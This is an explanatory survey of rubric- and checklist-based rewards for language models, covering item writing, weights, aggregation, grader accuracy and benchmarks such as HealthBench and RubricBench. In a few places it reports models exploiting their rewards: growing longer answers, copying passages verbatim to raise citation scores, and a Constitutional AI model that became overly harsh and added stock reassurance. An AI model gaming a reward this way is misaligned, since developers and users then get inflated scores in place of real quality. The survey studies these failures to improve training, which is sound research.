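# Rubric, checklist and rule-based rewards that separate item-by-item judgments from weights

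## The basic design: narrow questions, then a formula

Rubric, checklist and rule-based rewards are methods of scoring what a large language model writes. A second language model, the grader, answers narrow questions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or names the right drug, and a formula turns the answers into one number. Developers use that number to compare and train models. Each question is an item, a list of items is a rubric, and a rubric of yes/no items is a checklist. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a marker's unspoken sense of quality into written criteria that another marker can apply.

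The design separates two judgments that a single overall rating mixes. A grader decides whether a response contains an apology, which is close to a question of fact and can be answered correctly or incorrectly. How much an apology should count is a question of value, and the rubric puts such value judgments in a short list of numerical weights that a person can read, dispute and change.

### How a score changes a model

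Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score, called the reward. For each prompt, the training software samples several responses from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but the reward is otherwise the only guidance, so if longer answers score higher, the model learns to write longer answers.

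In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No program can do that for medical advice or a letter of condolence. The usual substitute has been a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and a response. People look at pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers fit the reward model to those choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

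$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the gap between two rewards as the log odds that a human labeller prefers one response to the other. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every response's score changes none of them, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning without another reward to compare it with.

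Much of the work on rubrics trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The standard version, as described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also divides each response's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Because only differences within the group affect training, an item in a weighted sum has no effect if all 16 responses meet it or none does, however large its weight.

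### What one overall score hides

Reward models can learn preferences that nobody has managed to write down, and Lambert describes learning from human feedback as a method that arose for such hard-to-specify problems. The drawback is that nobody can see what the score rewards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and that even when developers publish them, no one can feasibly understand or summarise their combined effect. Gunjal and colleagues add that reward models tend to overfit to surface features such as length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. A developer who notices that answers are growing longer cannot directly reduce the weight the reward model gives to length. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes this as a loss of control, because the criteria exist only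 in aggregate across a large volume of preference data.

Vague instructions make the problem worse because they leave labellers to decide what matters. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give an example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. When labellers ranked responses to users who had raised self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing such mistakes often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

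A developer can also skip the labellers and ask a strong language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. This is cheap, and the developer can read the judge's instructions, but still can't see how it weighs one quality against another. If the instructions say to reward helpful and accurate answers, the score for an accurate but curt answer depends on a trade-off they don't specify, and that trade-off may change from one prompt to the next. Wolfe lists several known biases of such judges, including biases toward longer responses, their own writing, and responses in a particular position in the prompt.

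### Two forerunners from 2022

In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a dialogue model whose developers had broken "good dialogue" into 23 rules in plain language. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that human raters judged each rule separately, which gave the developers more targeted judgments of how the model behaved. The developers then trained a second reward model to predict rule violations from those judgments. The final reward was the plain mean of the rule scores added to an ordinary preference score. Every rule counted the same, and the paper offers no way to make one rule outrank another except by changing the list. The approach also took a lot of human labour, with more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations by Mu and colleagues' count.

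Anthropic's Constitutional AI followed in December of that year and dropped human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles. For each comparison, their software drew one principle at random and showed it to a language model along with a conversation and two candidate responses, and the model picked the better one. A typical principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way and trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

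This met half of the complaint about overall scores, because 16 sentences are short enough for anyone to read, unlike 182,831 labels. But a sentence about what a wise and polite person would say leaves most of the decision to the model that applies it. Mu and colleagues object that general guidelines leave the AI "a large amount of discretion" over what counts as harmful. The principles also had no weights. Each had the same chance of selection, and whatever balance emerged between them became part of the fitted reward model. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against that reward model, their assistant became overly harsh toward some users and began to add stock phrases of reassurance to its answers. One of their remedies was to reword the principles to discourage over-reaction, and they judged the improvement by eye.

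Both systems ran on models that are now long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. Later work combined narrow questions, as in Sparrow, with a language model to answer them, as in Constitutional AI, and added explicit weights. OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 had all three. By 2026, Lambert described training on rubrics as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

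### Items, verdicts, weights, aggregation

Four parts make up every scheme of this kind, and a developer can change any one of them while leaving the others alone.

The grader checks a response against each item in the rubric. Some rubrics serve many prompts, while others belong to a single prompt. Lambert reprints one for a prompt in which the user plays a museum curator and wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten items range from mechanical (the response includes exactly five distinct artefacts) to fairly loose (the response communicates in a well-organised and coherent manner). Chen and colleagues call an item atomic when the grader has to judge only "whether", not "how much". Loose items restore some of the discretion the design was meant to remove, because the grader still has to decide what counts as coherent.

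A verdict is the grader's answer to one item. It can be a yes or no, a grade on a scale, or the probability that the grader assigns to "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) observes that confident graders assign probabilities close to 0 or 1, which behave much like yes/no answers.

The weight is the number that says how much a verdict counts, and aggregation is the rule that turns all the verdicts into one score. People often run these two together. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* keeps them apart as separate levels: weights rescale what each item contributes, while the aggregation method settles how the verdicts are mapped and combined. The most common rule is a weighted average. With $v_i$ for the verdict on item $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight,

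$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With yes/no verdicts and positive weights, the score runs from 0 if the response meets no items to 1 if it meets them all. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights so that scores stay comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. They also point out that a rubric whose only item is "the answer is correct", with a weight of 1, is equivalent to the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming.

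Suppose a user asks what to do about a minor burn, and a rubric has three items. Response A meets only the first, and response B meets the other two. Two developers agree on which items each response meets but give the items different weights.

| Item | Response A | Response B | First developer's weight | Second developer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | yes | no | 6 | 3 |
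| Says when to see a doctor | no | yes | 3 | 4 |
| Uses plain words throughout | no | yes | 1 | 3 |

The first developer's weights give A a score of 6/10 = 0.6 and B a score of (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. The second developer's weights give A 3/10 = 0.3 and B (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. The ranking reverses even though the grader's judgments are the same. A wins exactly when the first weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so choosing equal weights would also put B ahead, by 2/3 to 1/3.

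The reversal also changes what a model learns in training. If A and B were the only two responses in a GRPO group, the average would be 0.5 under both sets of weights. Subtracting that average and dividing by the standard deviation would turn the first developer's scores into +1 for A and −1 for B, and the second developer's into −1 for A and +1 for B. One model would learn to lead with the cold water and the other would learn to leave it out. Both would be pushed equally hard, even though the second gap (0.4) is twice the first (0.2), because with only two responses the division removes the size of the gap.

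Weights can also be negative, for things a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, which is to divide by the sum of the positive weights only, then raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. If the first developer added a penalty of −2 for talking down to the user, and A did so, its score would fall to (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, tying with B.

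These designs all use explicit aggregation, in which the grader judges each item separately and a fixed formula combines the judgments into a score. Gunjal and colleagues contrast this with implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric, including labels for each item's importance, and returns one overall score. Implicit aggregation spares the developer from tuning weights, but it leaves the weighing to the grader, which may not follow the labels. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an intermediate rule that gives credit for a group of items only if the response meets every item in the group.

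### Where the weights come from

In the simplest arrangement, whoever writes the items also sets their weights, such as the 6, 3 and 1 in the three-item example. This may be a physician or a policy team, but in *Rubrics as Rewards* and much of the work after it, a language model writes the items and rates their importance in the same pass. People can still inspect the result and overrule it, but when each of 20,000 prompts has a different rubric, few will read more than a sample.

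Developers can instead fit the weights to data, much as they fit a reward model to human comparisons, but with only a handful of numbers to adjust. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use rankings that follow from a written policy. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities of a response, learns how to weigh those qualities for each prompt. Developers then don't have to guess whether an apology deserves a weight of 2 or 3, but whoever decides which responses rank higher still makes a value choice that in effect sets the weights.

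The remaining option is to leave the balance unset until someone uses the model. Sparrow's developers already wanted the trade-off between their rules and general preference to be configurable at that point. SteerLM, a training method from Nvidia, partly allows this by teaching the model to follow a user's description of how much of each quality a response should have, such as high correctness and low verbosity.

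## Writing the items

Weights can only balance what the items cover. If no item in a medical rubric concerns drug interactions, no set of weights will reward a model for mentioning them.

### What makes an item gradable

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model rules for writing rubrics. Each item should cover one thing, have a yes/no answer that different graders would agree on, and contain the facts a grader needs. For example, an item should say "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "Mentions the capital city of Canada", so that the grader doesn't have to know the capital. Likewise, an item about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should name the three winners.

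If an item includes the facts needed to grade a response, a cheaper, less knowledgeable model can do the grading, but the writer is responsible for getting those facts right. If an item wrongly gives "Toronto" as the answer, the grader will look for "Toronto" and training will teach the model the mistake.

The rules also suggest that a model should fail about half the items. Verdicts on a yes/no item vary most when half the responses meet it, which suits GRPO because it learns only from differences within a group of responses.

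Items containing "and" often cover two things. *Chasing the Tail* gives the example of an item that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. If a response does only the first, a strict grader will answer no and a lenient one may answer yes. Splitting the item in two removes the ambiguity.

Splitting an item can also lose part of its meaning. Suppose a first-aid rubric has the item "says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes and then cover it", and a writer splits it into running water, 20 minutes, and covering the burn. A response that says to cover the burn and then cool it under running water for 20 minutes would meet all three, because none of them specifies the order. Splitting also changes the scoring. If the original item had a weight of 6 and each part gets 2, a response that only says to cover the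 burn now earns a third of the credit. If each part keeps the full 6, burn care counts three times as much relative to the rest of the rubric as before.

Overlapping items cause a similar distortion. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares them to two blood tests that both detect inflammation. A doctor who treats the two results as independent evidence counts the same fact twice.

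### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI relied on experts for the items in HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark for medical answers. It built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and 48,562 distinct items. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five qualities that the items cover: accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context, and following instructions.

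Some items carry negative points because they describe harmful content, so a model's score can fall below zero. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared research assistants that search the web. One small open model averaged −13.0 on HealthBench, while GPT-5 with search scored 59.5 on a sample of 100 conversations.

GPT-4.1 grades the items. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' verdicts about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. On questions where doctors often disagree, a grader can therefore disagree with them just as often and still meet this standard. The comparison also does not test whether the doctors chose the right items.

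OpenAI scores one subset, HealthBench Consensus, only on items that at least two physicians validated. In OpenAI's results for its 2025 models, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full benchmark and GPT-5 thinking scored 67.2. On the consensus items, they scored 88.7 and 95.7. GPT-4o met most of the criteria the physicians agreed on, so most of the difference between the models on the full benchmark came from other items.

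HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, changed both the conversations and how physicians settle on items. Physicians wrote the conversations themselves, using ChatGPT for Clinicians for care consultations, documentation and medical research. According to the abstract on Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* page, three or more physicians write each rubric and adjudicate it over three phases. OpenAI also selected conversations that were difficult for its own best models. LLM Reference gives the length-adjusted score as the standard one for comparing models. Adjusting for length makes sense for any rubric that mostly lists things to mention, since a longer answer can mention more of them.

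### What generated items miss

Few developers can hire 262 physicians to write rubrics, so language models write most training rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer, from which it could take the facts to check. Without a reference answer, the model has only the prompt and its own knowledge, and two studies from early 2026 show how much its rubrics leave out.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept what both supported. Most rubrics had four to six items. Some items covered requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. Language models then judged the pairs with no rubric,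 with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. For four of the seven models, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the better response.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

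Across all seven models, using a model's own rubric raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and replacing that rubric with the human one added another 26. Generating more items didn't close the gap. With just two randomly chosen human items per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% with its full self-written rubric.

In one prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the omission and ask for the rate. The model-generated rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3%. The accuracy gap between human and generated rubrics was widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs, where Gemini-3-Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own items and 91.3% with human items that specified when to refuse.

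The team made the pairs hard by favouring cases in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. On ordinary pairs the gap would probably be smaller. The paper also reports that 54% to 76% of generated items matched no human item and calls them hallucinations. That label is too harsh, because the annotators deliberately kept only essential requirements, so an unmatched item may be valid but minor. The omissions are more serious, since the best of the five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 53.8% of the human items.

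Generated items can also make a judge less accurate than having no items. Shen and colleagues tested this on 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, probably because an item like "shows clear reasoning" can't separate a correct solution from a fluent wrong one. When GPT-4o saw eight sample responses before writing its items, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Sample responses didn't always help, however. Llama 3.1-405B still did slightly worse with such a rubric than without one (56.0% against 57.4%), and so did both judges on a second benchmark, of human preferences.

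Shen and colleagues then added a procedure for repairing the items. A model splits any item that more than two of the eight sample responses meet, because items that most responses meet do little to distinguish them. It also removes overlapping items and any that favour responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. The average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.0% with equal weights and to 73.3% with weights that discount correlated items, so the repaired items and the new weights contributed about equally. This last filter relies on the stronger model's response being better in every respect, so it might discard a sound item about brevity if the weaker model happened to be more concise.

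The fall to 42.9% isn't a general rule, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newer judges in *RubricBench* gained a little from their own items. Human-written items aren't always best either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for questions that need long, researched answers. The paper's own rubrics won 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, rubrics that a language model wrote from memory won 40%, and human-written ones won 28%. A person working from the question alone may know what matters but still leave out much of what a good literature review would contain.

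Expert rubrics also vary more in length than model-written ones. *Rubricon* (2026) compares four datasets whose expert rubrics average between 7.4 and 30.5 items, with HealthBench at 14.7. Rubrics from a model prompted in one common way averaged between 19.5 and 22.1 items on all four.

### One list for every task

Some developers avoid writing a rubric per prompt by using one list of general qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that any such list fails for some possible standard of quality. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the scores that a fixed list of items gives to each prompt and response, and let $R$ be the response's true quality. For any list, there is an $R$ for which

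$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\beta} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\right)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(R)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any choice of weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $\beta$ can achieve. The right side is the error from guessing the average quality every time. So for this $R$, no weighting of the items predicts quality better than that guess.

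The proof is geometric. Weighted sums of $n$ items and a constant fill a space of at most $n+1$ dimensions. If there are enough different prompts and responses, the space of all possible quality standards has more dimensions than that, so at least one standard is at right angles to every such sum. Suppose a rubric for advice on burns has three items, covering water, doctors and plain words, but the user reads only Polish. If half the responses are in Polish, and language is unrelated to the three items, no weighting of those items can identify the responses this user can read.

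A fourth item about language would fix the example. The theorem shows that every list misses some standard, which is much weaker than showing that one standard is missed by every list. For any given $R$, a single item that measures $R$ would be enough. The risk comes from fixing the list before knowing the task, and someone who writes items for one prompt already knows the task. Formally, though, the theorem also covers lists generated for each prompt, including CARMO's, because "the verdict on the first item written for this prompt" is itself a fixed function of the prompt and response. It therefore can't show that generated lists are better. It applies only to weighted sums, and Gupta and colleagues present it as an account of how fixed criteria can fail, without claiming that it refutes the use of such criteria in practice.

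Experiments by Shao and colleagues slightly favour writing items for each question over using a single list. They trained a model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of scoring and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The model's average was 54.7 before training. With one general scoring prompt for all questions, it was 54.8 after training, with a gain on one benchmark and losses on the other three. The average rose to 55.6 with items that a language model wrote for each question from memory, and to 56.7 with items written after a web search.

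### Separating excellent responses from good ones

An item can be correct and specific and still be of little use if every competent response meets it. *Chasing the Tail* gives a mathematical reason for caring most about the best responses. If training maximises a reward $r$ while penalising drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result is a model that produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

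$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The exponential concentrates probability on whatever scores highest. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of responses receives 63% of the probability after training, and the entire bottom half receives less than 1%. Misranking two poor responses therefore costs almost nothing, whereas misranking the best ones can ruin the result. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best achievable performance at moderate amounts of drift.

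The starting model rarely produces excellent responses, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt. In each round, they scored a pool of responses with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared the top two and revised the items to capture what separated them. For a prompt about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, two responses tied at 18 points out of 20, because both gave the right diagnosis and called it an emergency. GPT-4.1 added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another about damage to further nerves. Only one response met them, and it scored 25 out of a new total of 27, while the other scored 22.

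The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on medical prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the better of two strong responses.

| Responses used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
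| One pair from a great model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from a great model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from 16 great models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The accuracies are below 50% because the team counted ties as errors. Training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses gave a win rate of 25.8%, so a rubric written from the prompt alone did worse than imitation. GPT-4.1 wrote the items and also judged the comparisons, which could inflate the win rates, but the HealthBench scores, which use items written by physicians, also rose.

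GPT-4.1 selects which differences, such as imaging, become rubric items, and the workflow has no outside check on whether a difference matters. A developer can also create the differences deliberately. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a model write and edit its own responses to a prompt, then revises the rubric over up to ten rounds of comparison.

### Items that change during training

A rubric that separates responses well at the start may stop doing so as the model improves or makes new kinds of mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, where one rubric item awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention it and get full marks, though one adds a useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other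 adds an irrelevant remark about solubility.

OnlineRubrics looks for differences between responses at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted items. After duplicates are removed, about eight new items are added to the original rubric for that step.

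The paper justifies this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Let $g_U$ be the update that the true reward would give the model's parameters $\theta$, $g_R$ the update from the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing items. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\right]} \; \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the last term is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing item lowers the bound on the error. But the bound assumes that every item already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, and nothing guarantees this for items that o3-mini generates.

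Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a system's responses with a baseline's, the win rate was 39.5% after training on items that o3-mini wrote in advance and 46.4% after training on human-written ones. Adding new items during training raised it to 55.0%. Drawing the new items from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1%, so comparing responses helped. But with AlpacaEval's correction for length, the improvement over human-written items shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4, which suggests that much of it came from longer responses.

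DR Tulu, an open model that writes research reports with citations, also gets new items as it trains. The item writer sees the prompt, the group's responses and what the model found in its searches. It proposes positive items for useful new information and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to improve citation scores. The software drops new items on which all responses score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores, though a wide spread doesn't show that an item matters. Items written from a web search before training stay in place throughout. In Shao and colleagues' tests, removing the changing items lowered scores by up to 2 points on average.

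Both methods leave the item writer unchanged. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the writer too, in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In their system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes a rubric from the prompt, and another, the judge, reads the rubric and two responses and picks a winner. Training alternates between the two. The writer gets a reward of 1 when the judge picks the response that the preference data marks as better, and 0 otherwise. Across ten sets of test comparisons, the trained pair averaged 74.8%, against 58.9% for the same base model, Qwen-3-8B, with prompting alone. The writer learns whatever items lead the judge to the labelled winner, so if labellers tended to favour long answers, it would also be rewarded for items that favour length. The judge weighs the items itself, without a fixed formula, so people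 can't read the weights as they can the items.

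## Grading the items, and whether it beats one overall judgment

Rubric schemes depend on model graders being much better at narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions running water, than at broad ones, such as how to rate the answer from 1 to 10. Since 2025, several groups have measured how good the graders are.

### From prompt to verdict

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reproduce the prompt they used to grade HealthBench answers. The grader sees the conversation and one item, but not the item's weight. It writes a short explanation and returns true or false. If the item has several parts, the response must meet all of them, though examples after "such as" are optional. For items with negative points, the grader must report whether the response did the undesirable thing, so a concise response gets "false"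 on "is overly verbose".

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so there is a probability behind every "yes". With access to these probabilities, a developer can turn them into a verdict $v$ in three ways:

$$v_{\text{yes/no}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{yes}) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$v_{\text{prob}} = P(\text{yes}) \qquad\qquad v_{\text{log-odds}} = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

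The table shows the results when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers.

| P(yes) | Yes/no | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 | 9.21 |

A yes/no verdict is the easiest kind of grade to check against a person's answer, but it discards the grader's uncertainty. With a cutoff of 0.5, a 0.55 probability of "yes" counts the same as 0.9999, while 0.45 counts as a "no". When every response in a GRPO group would get a "yes", probabilities between 0.6 and 0.95 still rank them. That ranking may not mean much, because 0.6 can mean either that the response partly meets the item or that the grader is uncertain.

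Log-odds preserve differences between very confident verdicts, whose probabilities all fall between 0.99 and 1. But log-odds have no upper limit, so one very confident verdict can outweigh the others. Suppose a rubric has three items of equal weight. A response with probabilities of 0.9999, 0.45 and 0.45 gets a total log-odds of 8.8, while one with 0.9 on every item gets 6.6. The first response scores higher even though it is more likely to fail than pass two of the items. If the probabilities were added instead, it would score lower, with 1.9 against 2.7.

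Some graders choose a level on a scale instead of yes or no. When the grader gives a probability for each level, a developer can score the item with the most probable level or with the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If level 1 has a probability of 0.4 and levels 2 and 3 have 0.3 each, the most probable level is 1 but the average is 1.9. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried both methods in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The average, rounded to the nearest level, was significantly more accurate on four of seven sets of rated texts and significantly less accurate on none.

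### How often graders get an item right

Narrow questions leave the grader less discretion and let developers measure its mistakes. A developer can have people answer the same item for a few hundred responses, count how often they disagree with the grader, and reword the item if the count is too high. A mistake is much harder to define when the grader gives an overall score, such as 7 out of 10.

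Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured this on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word pieces) and step-by-step records of coding agents at work averaging 49,400. Two groups of annotators independently labelled 2,458 pairs of an output and an item. They agreed on 90.4% and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on items the output meets and its accuracy on items the output fails, so guessing scores 50.

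| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (2024) | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best graders come close to the human annotators. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that is cheap to run, also comes close on research reports, which supports the claim that narrow questions make smaller graders usable. It falls far behind on coding records, where the evidence may be spread over many steps. OpenAI's 2024 work on rule-based rewards also compared graders of different sizes.

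If a grader is 90% accurate on each item and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of ten items right only 35% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that graders typically erred by giving credit for partial fulfilment or by adding demands that the item didn't contain. They had removed ambiguous, subjective and compound items beforehand, about 6% of the total, so accuracy is likely to be lower on carelessly written items.

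Graders' scores also depend heavily on which items they are tested on. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether responses followed instructions and split them into an easy set and a hard set. The hard set contains only items on which four graders had repeatedly disagreed, so scores on it do not reflect everyday error rates. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many benchmarks used as their grader, scored 84.4 on the easy set and 56.0 on the hard one. Among newer models on the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7, GPT-5.1 72.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0. OpenAI's o3 had the top score, 84.8, but this deserves little weight because o3 was one of the two models that set the labels. In a check of 160 labels from both sets, people agreed with 85%.

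Experts also disagree with one another on professional work. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three experts and three models graded 4,052 items on financial reports. The models agreed with the experts 84.8% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. When the models disagreed with each other, the experts usually did too, so disagreement among the models is a useful sign of a doubtful item. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared models with the majority judgment of three experts on 100 samples. The models matched the majority 78–84% of the time on whether the work addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. The models were stricter than the experts on individual rubric items, probably because the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently.

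Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and similar models with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts, and found that scales caused more trouble than yes/no items. On essays by language learners, the language models matched the human rating 14–30% of the time, while an individual human rater matched it 51% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the language models matched it 39–55% of the time, less often than the 60% they would have scored by always guessing the same level. On six of the seven sets with scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did.

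A grader's consistent tendency to rate too low is fairly easy to correct. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues proposed one way in *LLM-Rubric* (2024). The grader gives a probability for each possible answer to each item, and a small neural network, fitted to human ratings, uses those probabilities to predict the overall rating a particular person would give. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that such a network would correct for a constant offset. The drawback of fitting the aggregation this way is that a network, unlike a weighted sum, has no single weight per item that people can read and change.

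### Repeated votes and panels

Grading an item several times and taking the majority answer removes some noise. In tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time, and strong graders are already consistent. In *Rubricon*, eight runs of GPT-5 mini agreed with one another on 97.2% of items.

A panel of different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do conflicts. Peng and colleagues found that the sets of wrong verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by just 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. But when Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The results differ partly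 because the 96% figure covers only confident mistakes, which other models are most likely to share. Also, most of the Rao and Callison-Burch sets used scales, and human raters may follow conventions that the items don't state, which models that have never seen them will all miss.

### One item per call or the whole list

Grading each item in a separate call requires sending the response to the grader once per item. Grading the whole list in a single call takes less compute, but it risks what psychologists call a halo effect, in which an overall impression of the work influences the marks on each criterion.

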